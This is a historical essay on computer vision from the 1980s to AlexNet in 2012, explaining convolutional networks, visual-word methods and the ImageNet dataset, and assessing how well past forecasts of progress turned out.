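DARPA abandoned the vehicle in the late 1980s, and the 1992 target passed without a driverless scout. In 2005, five vehicles completed a 212-kilometre desert course in a DARPA race. The winner averaged about 30 kilometres an hour, relied heavily on lasers and satellite positioning, and didn't have to identify anything. Even if that race counts as meeting the target, DARPA's date was off by more than a decade.

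### Japan's Fifth Generation

DARPA's plan followed Japan's Fifth Generation project, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981 and started in April 1982. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, Gaines describes how much this shocked Western computer scientists. Tohru Moto-oka, who chaired the project's main committee, wrote that the intelligence of these systems would be "greatly improved to match that of a human being".

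The plan included vision because the ministry wanted computers that anyone could use, through speech, writing and pictures instead of typed commands. Gaines calls the project's objectives less specific than those of a separate Japanese effort to build fast scientific computers. The project had firm numbers for logical reasoning, with an eventual goal of a billion inferences a second, but Gaines gives no comparable figure for recognising images.

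Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, reports that the project spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) between 1982 and 1992 and employed around 100 young engineers. It developed parallel computers for logical inference but didn't produce a machine that saw like a person. In the project's early years, its central institute did little direct work on the human side of computing.

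The Fifth Generation's vision aims were too vague to score. Moto-oka's statement about human intelligence can be scored if it applies to the end of the project, in which case it was wrong. DARPA was about as wrong, but it left a list that readers can check line by line.

### The neocognitron

In 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a simulated network, the neocognitron, that learned its own features. He based its design on the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had found that some cells in the visual system of cats respond to an edge in one particular place, while others respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area.

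The neocognitron alternates two kinds of unit in the same way. S-cells detect one small feature, such as a short vertical stroke, at every position in the image. Each C-cell takes input from a small group of S-cells and responds if any of them does, so a stroke can move a little without changing the result. The next layer of S-cells detects combinations of features, such as corners, and the layers continue until a single unit responds to a whole character.

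Fukushima repeatedly showed the network the digits 0 to 4 on a 16-by-16 grid, without labels. It learned to respond differently to each digit, even when he moved or slightly distorted the shapes. This small demonstration did not show how well such a network would read strangers' handwriting.

### How a convolutional network reads a digit

Researchers also needed a good way to train a network with several layers. *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of AI, traces the method that caught on, backpropagation, to a 1986 article by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Backpropagation compares the network's output with the correct answer and calculates, from the last layer back to the first, how much each weight contributed to the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error.

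Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used backpropagation to train layers like Fukushima's, producing a convolutional network. Its basic operation, convolution, slides a small filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies each weight in the filter by the brightness underneath and adds up the products.

Suppose a row of six pixels has brightness 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9, dark on the left and bright on the right, and a filter has the weights −1, 0 and 1. On the first three pixels, the filter gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 0) = 0. Moving it right one pixel at a time gives 9, 9 and 0, so it responds only around the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the response moves with it, and the four results become 0, 0, 9 and 9. A unit that keeps only the largest result outputs 9 in both cases, so it detects the edge without depending on its exact position.

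In practice the filters are squares, and training sets their weights. Using the same filter across the whole image greatly reduces the number of weights to learn. The first layer of LeNet-5, LeCun's 1998 network, applies six filters of 5 by 5 pixels to an image of 32 by 32. Each filter has 25 weights plus a constant, so the layer has 156 numbers to learn. If each of the 784 positions in just one of the six resulting maps had its own weight for every pixel, that map would need about 800,000. A network with fewer numbers to learn needs fewer examples, and it doesn't have to learn what a vertical stroke looks like separately in each part of the image.

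The 1989 network was trained on 7,291 digits that the US Postal Service had collected from handwritten ZIP codes on real envelopes, each shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. It had 9,760 adjustable numbers. It misread 5 percent of 2,007 digits not used in training. If errors on different digits were independent, nearly one in four five-digit ZIP codes would contain at least one. Rejecting about 12 percent of the digits as doubtful reduced the error rate on the rest to 1 percent.

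LeNet-5 had about 60,000 adjustable numbers and learned from 60,000 digits. It misread 0.95 percent of 10,000 test digits, or 0.8 percent when the researchers added distorted copies to the training set. The 1989 and 1998 figures come from different test sets, so the fall from 5 percent to under 1 percent is only a rough measure of progress.

NCR began using the Bell Labs technology in its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. LeCun and his colleagues reported that on machine-printed business cheques the complete system read 82 percent of the amounts correctly, got 1 percent wrong and passed the remaining 17 percent to a person. Such a system is useful to a bank even though it can't read every cheque.

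### Why the method stayed with digits

In hindsight, a network that could read cheques in 1996 looks like an early version of the one that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012. LeCun explained the delay by saying, "We just did not have the computers that we needed" (Bohannon 2014, in *Science*), and researchers also lacked the data.

Training the 1989 network for 23 passes through its examples took about three days on a Sun workstation. The 2012 winner learned from 1.2 million photographs, about 165 times as many pictures. Each was 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, nearly 600 times as many values as in one of the digits. If the work grows in proportion to both the number of pictures and the values in each, the same workstation would have needed around 800 years. This rough estimate is for the 1989 design, which had 9,760 adjustable numbers, compared with about 60 million in the 2012 network.

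Computers improved for decades before AI researchers benefited much. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimates that the typical AI program ran at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second) from 1960 to 1990. Processors became far cheaper, but budgets fell just as fast. Researchers worked on $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their computers became much faster only in the 1990s, reaching 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997.

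Labelled photographs were just as scarce. Digits were different, because they come in only ten classes and the Postal Service had plenty of them. One of the larger object collections of the 1990s, from Columbia University in 1996, had 7,200 pictures of 100 objects, each rotated on a turntable against a black background. Bohannon exaggerates in writing that a network needed millions of labelled images of a dog to learn what a dog looks like, since the ImageNet challenge had about 1,200 training photographs per category. Even so, collecting that many for each of 1,000 categories would have been hard without the web.

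Lack of hardware and data probably isn't the whole explanation. *Between the Booms* describes how neural networks had disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s and remained marginal until the 2010s, despite a burst of interest in the mid-1990s. Lazebnik's lectures criticise vision researchers for preferring methods that could already do interesting things over more promising ones that couldn't yet do so.

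The digit results also gave outsiders little reason to switch to convolutional networks. In LeCun's own 1998 comparison, a support vector machine, a rival learning method without convolutional layers, matched LeNet-5's best error rate of 0.8 percent on small, centred, black-and-white images. A forecaster in 1999 who took the cheque readers as proof that convolutional networks would win on photographs would have been right, but more confident than the evidence justified.

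### Moravec's hardware forecast

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, thought AI mainly lacked computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that John McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field instead needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

To estimate how much power a machine would need, Moravec started with the retina, the part of the nervous system whose job he thought he could best compare with a computer program. It sends about a million signals to the brain, each reporting an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and it does this about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So

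1,000,000 signals × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up the estimate for the retina gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, for the whole brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, predicted that cheap machines would have this much power in the 2020s.

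The date comes from extrapolating the growth in computing power. A personal computer in 1997 had a little over 100 MIPS and was a million times too slow, a gap of about 20 doublings. Moravec reported that computing power per dollar had doubled every two years until the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. At these rates, 20 doublings would take until 2037, 2027 or 2017, respectively.

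The step from retina to brain is the weakest in Moravec's estimate. In the 1980s he scaled up by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second. He got 100 trillion only after switching to volume, which assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Even if the brain needs ten times more computing than he thought, computers that double in speed every 18 months would reach that level only five years later.

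Moravec offered computer chess as a check on his figure for the brain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or one thirtieth of that figure. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is weak support, because nobody had measured that efficiency beforehand, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

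The 1998 forecast was his fourth. An early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, claimed that the gap between computers and brains, then about a millionfold, could close in ten years. Readers can follow the changes in his forecasts through his 2004 account.

| When he made it | Power needed, in operations a second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
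| Late 1970s | About 1 trillion | A supercomputer | About 2000, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The first two forecasts depended on funding that never came, so they didn't strictly fail. But between 1974 and 1998 the wait he expected grew from ten years to about thirty, and the computing power he thought necessary grew a hundredfold. By 1998 the fastest supercomputers could do a few trillion operations a second, enough by his original estimate, but they didn't have anything close to human intelligence.

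Moravec's hardware predictions have held up very well. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, has a peak speed of about 105 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the card's price is about $1,000 in 1998 dollars, not counting the rest of the computer. The card reaches this speed only when it can do many similar calculations at once, which Moravec's general-purpose instructions don't require. Even allowing for that, his predictions were accurate to within a few years over almost thirty years.

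It is less clear what forecasters can predict from hardware. A personal computer reached his figure for the retina around 2000, and it could then detect edges and movement in live video, as he had calculated. But it couldn't name the objects in a photograph for another twelve years. His calculation covers the computation needed to run a program as capable as a brain, but not the computation needed to find one. These amounts were very different for LeCun's network, which took three days to train and could then read more than ten digits a second.

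The economist Robin Hanson raised another problem in March 1998, in a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. If AI advances with the speed of the typical researcher's computer, he asked, why not dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers? Moravec replied that people had tried special computers for vision, but ordinary computers had overtaken them before they were usable. In the early 1980s, money alone wouldn't have been enough, because the most powerful conventional computers of 1983 ran at 30 to 40 MIPS by DARPA's figures, at most 4 percent of what Moravec thought was needed to match a retina.

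## Shared photo test sets and measured progress, 2000–2011

Digital cameras and the web gave vision researchers a supply of ordinary photographs that they had lacked in the 1990s. During the 2000s, several groups collected, labelled and shared sets of photographs, and researchers elsewhere began reporting scores on the same pictures. Outsiders could then see how well computers classified photographs and how fast they were improving, provided the scores were a reliable measure of that ability.

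### Visual words

Most of the leading programs described a photograph as a collection of small patches, counted how often each kind of patch occurred, and learned from labelled examples which counts went with which object. They no longer searched a picture for the parts of an object, such as a chair.

The program first picks out perhaps a thousand patches, either at corners and spots or on a regular grid. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a local descriptor. The most popular descriptor was SIFT, which David Lowe of the University of British Columbia introduced in 1999. SIFT divides the patch into a four-by-four grid of squares and measures how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each square, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. A piece of tyre produces high numbers for the directions across the tyre and low ones for the directions along it. The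 program then scales the numbers to a fixed overall magnitude, so stronger light hardly affects them. Moving the tyre by a pixel or two doesn't change them much either. Lazebnik's lecture history *Computer vision* lists SIFT among the important methods that the field "unaccountably ignored" at first.

Another descriptor, HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), came out in 2005. It measures directions in much the same way, but over a grid that covers a whole window, such as one the size of a standing person. It keeps the rough layout of the object, which made it popular for detection, where a program slides the window across the picture and tests each position.

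The next step needs a dictionary, which the program builds beforehand from its training photographs. It collects the descriptors from these photographs and picks, say, 1,000 at random as starting centres. It assigns every descriptor to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its descriptors, and repeats both steps until the centres stop moving. This procedure is called k-means clustering, and each final centre is a visual word. The words have no labels, but one might correspond to thin curves and another to lines of mortar.

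The program replaces each patch of the bicycle photograph with the nearest visual word and counts how often each word appears. With a toy dictionary of three words (thin curve, crossed spokes and mortar line) and ten patches, the counts might be 3, 2 and 5. The program keeps only this list of counts, called a histogram.

The last step is a support vector machine, the learning method that had matched LeNet-5 on digits. In its simplest form it gives each word a weight and adds a constant. If the weights for "bicycle" are 2, 3 and −1 and the constant is −4, the score is

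(2 × 3) + (3 × 2) + (−1 × 5) − 4 = 3

A score above zero means "bicycle". A photograph of the bare wall, with counts of 0, 0 and 10, scores −14. Training sets the weights to leave the widest gap between the bicycles and everything else. For 1,000 categories, researchers can train 1,000 of these classifiers and take the five highest-scoring labels as the program's guesses.

This avoids some of the problems that made hand-written models fail. A chair pushed under a table still has plenty of visible patches, and the program can count them without first identifying which ones belong to the chair. But counting discards the patches' positions, so a bicycle cut into pieces would have nearly the same histogram as a whole one. A common remedy, the spatial pyramid, makes separate histograms for the whole picture, its quarters and its sixteenths, 21 in all.

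If most of the bicycles in the training photographs lean against brick walls, the program will also give mortar lines a positive weight, and may then call an empty wall a bicycle. That weight would raise the program's score on a test set whose bicycles also lean against brick walls.

### Caltech-101 and a warning from neuroscience

Fei-Fei Li built one of the first standard collections, Caltech-101, as a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology. It has about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories, such as planes, faces and flamingos, plus a set of background pictures. Researchers usually trained their programs on 15 or 30 pictures per category. Random guessing is correct less than 1 percent of the time.

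Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo (2008), in *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?*, report that researchers considered scores above about 40 percent substantial progress. By 2006 the best systems scored above 60 percent. This was still well below human performance, but the field seemed to be heading in the right direction.

Pinto and his colleagues, who studied vision in the brain, tested this impression with a model that should have failed, because nothing in it helped it recognise an object in a new position, at a new size or from a new angle. It imitated only the first stage of visual processing in the cortex. The program made each picture grey, shrank it to 150 pixels along its longer side, and applied 96 filters that respond to stripes of different widths and directions. A standard linear classifier then used the filters' output to label the picture.

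The model got 61 percent right with 15 training pictures per category and 67 percent with 30, matching or beating five systems published in 2006. A classifier working directly on the pixels got only 16 and 17 percent, so the filters clearly mattered. But the model had matched the best programs in the field with no way to handle the main difficulty of recognition.

A second test should have been far easier because it had only two categories, cars and planes. Pinto and his colleagues generated the pictures from three-dimensional computer models, so they could control how much each object's position, size and angle varied. As they increased the variation, the model's accuracy fell to 50 percent, the level expected from guessing. More training pictures barely helped. At one level of variation, going from 100 to 1,530 per category raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points.

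They concluded that the model's good score reflected a weakness in Caltech-101. People had framed most of the photographs carefully, so the objects varied less than they do in life, and the backgrounds tended to go with the categories. Only the simple model was run on the second test, so the result doesn't prove that the rival systems were equally poor. But if scores on Caltech-101 rose from 40 to 60 percent, a forecaster couldn't tell from that whether programs were getting better at recognising objects or at exploiting the way people took the photographs.

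The problem persisted on Caltech-256, the larger and harder successor to Caltech-101. With 15 training pictures per category, the same model got 24 percent right, which was competitive with early published results.

### PASCAL VOC

European researchers ran a yearly contest with more difficult photographs, the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge, or PASCAL VOC. It began in 2005 (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2010, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*) and ended in 2012. The photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and by the later years they covered 20 classes of object, including cars, cows, sofas and people.

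A classification program had to report how confident it was that a photograph contained, say, a car. The organisers ranked the photographs by confidence and calculated the average precision. If the three photographs with cars rank first, second and fourth, the share of photographs with cars down to each of those places is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which averages 92 percent. A program that ranks photographs at random scores roughly the share that contain a car, so the same skill gives a higher score when the class is more common.

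The contest's scores from 2005 to 2012 don't form a single comparable series. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues explain in their retrospective, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, that the organisers used new photographs each year up to 2008. From 2009 they kept the old ones and added more, so that they could run later programs on the 2009 test photographs. Even then, the later programs might have had more training photographs, and in 2010 the organisers changed how they calculated average precision.

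Scores mostly rose. In 2012 the winning method in the main classification contest beat the previous year's best score in 19 of the 20 classes, all but potted plants. It averaged about 82 percent across all classes, with scores ranging from 97 percent for aeroplanes to 58 percent for potted plants. It used visual words, a spatial pyramid and a support vector machine, with additions such as treating different types of chair separately.

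Detection scores were much lower. The winner averaged about 41 percent, and no program scored above 20 percent on chairs. A forecaster using the contest's results in 2012 could have been optimistic or pessimistic about how close computers were to recognising objects, depending on which task they looked at.

Progress was also less steady than the organisers had expected. Everingham and colleagues found that promising new ideas sometimes needed time before they scored well, and warned researchers not to discard one because of its benchmark score. The warning also applies to forecasters, because a table of winners can easily leave out the method that will win later.

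### How Li built ImageNet

Li became a professor at Princeton in January 2007 and set out to build a far larger collection. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* traces her ambition to an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, so that "husky" comes under "dog" and "dog" under "mammal". She dropped verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories.

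Her team found candidate pictures through search engines. A search for "poodle" mostly returns tidy, centred portraits, so the team also used longer queries, such as Li and Krishna's example "German shepherd in the kitchen". The team translated its queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Someone then had to check each picture. In slides from 2017, Li and Deng, in *Where have we been?*, set out the calculation for 40,000 possible categories with 10,000 candidate pictures each, three people checking every picture, and a speed of two pictures a second:

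40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years

That is 19 years of continuous work, or more than 80 years at normal working hours. Li had planned to use Princeton undergraduates. She and Jia Deng, her graduate student, also considered letting programs do part of the selection, but a collection chosen by programs could be no better than the best programs of the time.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for money, made the project possible. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries looked at sets of pictures, each set with a definition, and marked the ones that showed the object. As Russakovsky and colleagues describe, at least ten people voted on a first batch for each category, and a program used their answers to work out how much agreement the rest of the category needed. Pictures of cats needed few votes, while pictures of Burmese cats might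 need five. When the organisers later checked 1,500 of the contest's test pictures by hand, they found five wrong labels.

ImageNet came out in 2009 and eventually had over 14 million pictures. By Li and Deng's count, PASCAL VOC had about 30,000.

### Why colleagues doubted it

A few months into the project, a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far" and should grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. According to Understanding AI, people doubted that the learning methods of the day would benefit from so many pictures. Most researchers worked on better methods and tested them on small collections. Some who built collections wanted more detail instead of more pictures. LabelMe's pictures, for example, had outlines around the separate objects in each scene.

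Most of this evidence comes from Li herself, looking back after she had been proved right. She also mentions that the leading vision conference gave ImageNet only a poster in 2009, but this shows little about what colleagues thought, because most papers at such conferences get a poster. In any case, people who expected researchers to keep using classifiers built on visual words had good reason to think 14 million pictures were too many. A bicycle classifier of this kind has one weight per word, and once it has been trained on enough pictures of bicycles to set those weights, more pictures won't help much.

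### The contests of 2010 and 2011

Li and her colleagues started the ImageNet challenge to draw attention to the collection. Eleven teams entered in 2010. NEC Labs America and its university partners won with a top-5 error of 28.2 percent, using SIFT, a second descriptor, two ways of turning patches into visual words, and a support vector machine. The median team's error was 58.3 percent, so using the standard method did not guarantee a good result.

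Only four teams entered in 2011. Xerox Research Centre Europe, which had come second the year before, won with an error of 25.8 percent. It also used a support vector machine, but replaced plain counts with Fisher vectors, which keep more of the information in each patch by recording how the patches near each visual word differ from it on average.

*Top-5 error in the first two ImageNet contests, in percent, from Russakovsky and colleagues*

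| Team | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| NEC Labs America and partners | 28.2 | Did not enter |
| Xerox Research Centre Europe | 33.6 | 25.8 |
| University of Amsterdam and partner | Did not enter | 31.0 |
| University of Tokyo | 44.6 | 36.0 |
| National Institute of Informatics, Tokyo | 74.2 | 50.5 |

The best score improved by 2.4 percentage points, so a straight line reaches human level only around 2020. But all three institutions that entered both years improved by much more. Xerox's error fell by 7.8 points, the University of Tokyo's by 8.6 and the National Institute of Informatics' by 23.7. The winning score improved so little partly because the 2010 winner didn't enter again.

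This may mean less than it seems to, because teams that start further behind can catch up by copying the leaders, and the change of categories between the contests may have made the test easier. Still, an observer who looked only at the winners would have underestimated how fast individual teams were improving. Later readers may not see the 2011 result. For example, the table of winning scores in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) skips from 2010 to 2012.

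Li was discouraged. In her memoir, which Understanding AI quotes, she recalls that the 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing work and that in 2011 "true progress seemed all but absent". She began to wonder whether the critics had been right and ImageNet was too much for most programs. The results of the first two contests supported them. More elaborate ways of describing patches had improved visual words, but the extra photographs hadn't produced a dramatic improvement.

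### Training on one collection and testing on another

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) asked whether any of these collections represented the visual world. They credited shared collections with much of the field's progress but complained that some had become "closed worlds unto themselves", where researchers competed over a single number.

Their most direct test was to train a standard program to recognise cars or people in one collection and then try it on another. Because the labels mean the same thing in both, a program that has learned what a car looks like should do about equally well on each. The results were evidence of several kinds of bias in the popular collections. Adding training pictures from other collections often made a program worse at its original test, although more examples normally help.

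These biases can arise without anyone making a mistake. Photographs from sales advertisements will show clean cars from the front corner, while street scenes will show half-hidden cars from behind. The choice of photographs without cars also matters, because a program that has only had to distinguish cars from animals and furniture may never learn to distinguish them from vans.

ImageNet and PASCAL VOC both drew on Flickr, but Russakovsky and colleagues found that the labelled object fills 36 percent of the picture in the average ImageNet category and 24 percent in the average PASCAL category. A web page accompanying Torralba and Efros's paper has a game in which readers match pictures to twelve collections, which would be impossible if each collection were a fair sample of the world.

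Forecasters can use ImageNet scores directly to predict results on ImageNet, but to predict how well a program will recognise objects on a factory floor or from a moving car, they must also estimate how much accuracy it will lose on unfamiliar pictures. Researchers in 2011 had little data for that estimate because papers hardly ever compared results across image collections.

### Karpathy's forecast

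In April 2011 Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student, made one of the few numerical forecasts about image classification from this period. His forecast was about CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures. The pictures are in colour, 32 pixels square, and divided into ten categories such as birds, cats and dogs.

In his blog post *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), Karpathy wrote that the best program was about 80 percent correct. To find out how well a person would do, he wrote code that showed him one picture at a time, and he sorted each into one of ten categories. He got about 94 percent of 400 pictures right. With a sample that small, his true rate could easily have been two points higher or lower. He thought some of the pictures he missed were unfair.

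The best program, by Adam Coates and colleagues, was a relative of the visual-words method with a dictionary of 4,000 words. A version with 1,600 words scored 77 percent. When Karpathy replaced the learned words with random patches from the training pictures, it still scored 74 percent, so a better dictionary evidently added little. Increasing the dictionary from 1,600 to 4,000 words, a factor of 2.5, had added three percentage points. If each further increase by that factor added another three, the program would need nearly 400,000 words to reach 95 percent.

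Karpathy predicted that it would be hard to go above 80 percent, but that improvements "might be possible up to range of about 85-90%". He gave two main reasons:

- The objects within a category varied enormously. The birds were of many species and appeared at every size and angle, and sometimes only part of the bird was visible. Cats and dogs were worse because of their many poses.
- The training set was too small to contain examples of everything in the test set. He based this on looking up the training pictures most similar to a given picture.

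He was also puzzled that a program could reach 80 percent at all. He guessed that the blurred overall look of a picture narrowed the choice to two or three categories, and that a distinctive detail, such as a patch of fur or a pointed ear, then identified the right one. If so, the remaining mistakes would be on pictures with no such detail, and a better dictionary wouldn't fix them.

In 2015 he added a note to the post saying that the prediction was "way off", because the best systems had reached 95 percent accuracy. He had expected the error rate to fall from 20 percent to between 10 and 15 percent, but it fell to 5 percent, slightly below his own error rate.

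Of his reasons, the one about the lack of training data proved wrong. CIFAR-10 still had the same 50,000 training pictures in 2015, and its birds and dogs were as varied as he had said, but this variety didn't set the limit he expected. He had reasoned that a program couldn't learn to classify a test picture if the training set contained nothing similar. This is roughly true of a program that compares whole pictures. But the convolutional networks that exceeded his forecast build features in layers, so they can learn about a dog's head from one picture and its pose from another. Researchers also enlarged the training set by adding shifted and mirrored copies, much as LeCun had added distorted digits in 1998.

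Karpathy's score might have made him more cautious about the ceiling. It showed that the pictures contained enough information for 94 percent accuracy, so any lower limit had to come from what a program could learn from 50,000 examples. But he had been looking at real birds and dogs all his life, and nobody in 2011 could say how much of that experience a program would need. He did identify this weak point, making the 85 to 90 percent range depend on "how wrong I am about the lack of training data".

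Kahneman's curriculum team had been too optimistic after studying the details of its own project, but Karpathy studied the details of CIFAR-10 more closely than almost anyone and they made him too pessimistic. He examined how hard the pictures were and how the best existing program worked, and he could learn little from either about a different kind of program.

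## The 2012 ImageNet result and who expected it

A convolutional network from the University of Toronto won the third ImageNet challenge, in 2012, with a top-5 error of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student, designed the network and entered it with fellow student Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. They called their entry SuperVision, but people now call the network AlexNet. The runner-up used Fisher vectors, the refinement of visual words that had won in 2011.

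Some accounts, such as the table in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, give AlexNet's error as 16.4 percent rather than 15.3. Both figures are correct. A single network had an error of 18.2 percent, and averaging the predictions of five networks reduced this to 16.4. Adding two more networks that had first trained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million photographs, reduced it to 15.3.

### How AlexNet works

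AlexNet has the same basic design as LeCun's digit readers, but with 60 million adjustable numbers it is about a thousand times as large as LeNet-5. Its input is a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. The first layer slides 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels across the photograph, four pixels at a time. Four more convolutional layers each detect patterns in the output of the layer before. After the first, second and fifth convolutional layers, the network keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood.

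The last three layers are fully connected, so each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. The final layer produces a score for each of the 1,000 categories. To turn these scores into probabilities, the network raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If there were only three categories, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first step would give 7.4, 2.7 and 1, and the second would give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. AlexNet's five guesses are the five most probable labels.

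Based on the filter sizes that Krizhevsky and colleagues report, the five convolutional layers contain only about 2.3 million of the network's 60 million parameters. Even so, removing any of the middle layers raised the top-1 error by about two percentage points.

Training such a large network quickly required a change to its units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies a function to the total, x. Older networks often used tanh(x), an S-shaped curve that levels off for large positive and negative totals. Backpropagation multiplies its corrections by the slope of this curve, which is 1 at x = 0 but only about 0.01 at x = 3, so a unit on the flat part hardly learns. AlexNet instead used max(0, x), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope is 1 for every positive total. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small network with these rectified linear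 units, or ReLUs, reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh units.

The network's size also made it likely to overfit, that is, to memorise the training pictures instead of learning what they have in common. Choosing one label out of 1,000 takes about ten yes-or-no answers, so the 1.2 million labels provided about 12 million answers to set 60 million numbers. The team used two main methods to reduce overfitting.

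The first was data augmentation, which makes extra training pictures by altering the existing ones. Krizhevsky's program cut random 224-pixel squares out of 256-pixel photographs and mirrored half of them, since mirroring rarely changes what kind of object a picture shows. By the team's count, this gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each photograph, though most were nearly identical. The program also varied the colours slightly to imitate changes in lighting.

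The second remedy was dropout. At each training step, the program switched off a random half of the units in the first two fully connected layers. This kept a unit from depending on particular other units to correct its errors, so it had to learn something useful by itself. After training, the program used all the units and halved their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

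The team trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which were sold for playing video games. A graphics card contains hundreds of simple processors that work in parallel, so it can apply the same filter to many parts of a picture at once. A single card didn't have enough memory for the network, so Krizhevsky put half the filters on each card and had them exchange results only at certain layers. About 90 passes through the 1.2 million photographs took five to six days.

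### Data, computing power and methods

The Toronto team measured how much several parts of the system contributed by comparing networks with and without them. The figure for dropout comes from an earlier version of the network, which Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two colleagues described in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012).

| Change | Fall in top-1 error, in points | Fall in top-5 error, in points |
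|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 6.2 | Not reported |
| Two cards and a larger network | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging over ten crops of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Adjusting each unit's output for strong neighbours | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Varying the colours | Over 1 | Not reported |
| Averaging five networks | Not reported | 1.8 |
| Training first on all of ImageNet, with one extra layer | Not reported | 1.6 |

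These gains can't be added together, because they come from different networks and partly from different test images. Dropout helped so much because the network was large enough to overfit badly without it.

More data was clearly not sufficient. The runner-up had the same 1.2 million photographs and did slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Training AlexNet on about twelve times as many photographs reduced its top-5 error by only 1.6 points, less than averaging five networks did. But this measures the value of going from 1.2 million to 15 million photographs, and earlier collections had only tens of thousands of labelled pictures. Krizhevsky and his colleagues call ImageNet "the essential missing ingredient" because they thought those collections were too small for learning to recognise objects in realistic settings.

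The experiment was possible only with enough computing power. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), by a Swiss group, estimates that a graphics card trained large networks more than 50 times faster than an ordinary processor. If that held for AlexNet, a single processor would have needed about a year and a half for the training that two cards did in under a week.

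The team's training methods determined how well it used its data and hardware. According to Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough to dominate Silicon Valley*, Krizhevsky spent six months matching the existing scores on ImageNet and another six reaching the winning score. He had the photographs and graphics cards throughout, so the gain in the second six months gives some idea of how much the improved methods contributed.

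The network probably would have lost if any one of the three causes had been missing, so for forecasting it is more useful to ask which arrived last than which mattered most. Convolutional networks were over twenty years old, programmable graphics cards were about five, ImageNet was three, and dropout was new that year.

### Earlier wins on graphics cards

Others had trained neural networks on graphics cards before the Toronto team. Dan Cireşan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their colleagues at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, had been setting records this way since 2010. *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010) explains that the cards were hard to use until 2007 because programmers had to translate every calculation into a series of drawing operations.

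The group set its first record on MNIST, a standard test of handwritten digit recognition, with a plain network and ordinary backpropagation. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, January 2011) reported convolutional networks with the best published scores on three tests, including CIFAR-10. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported larger gains, using the averaged predictions of several networks.

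*Error rates of neural networks before the 2012 contest, in percent*

| Published | Test | Neural network | Best rival or earlier result | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | CIFAR-10 | 19.5 | About 20 | About 6 |
| 2011 contest | German traffic signs | 0.5 | About 1.6 | 1.2 |
| February 2012 | CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 18.5 | About 6 |
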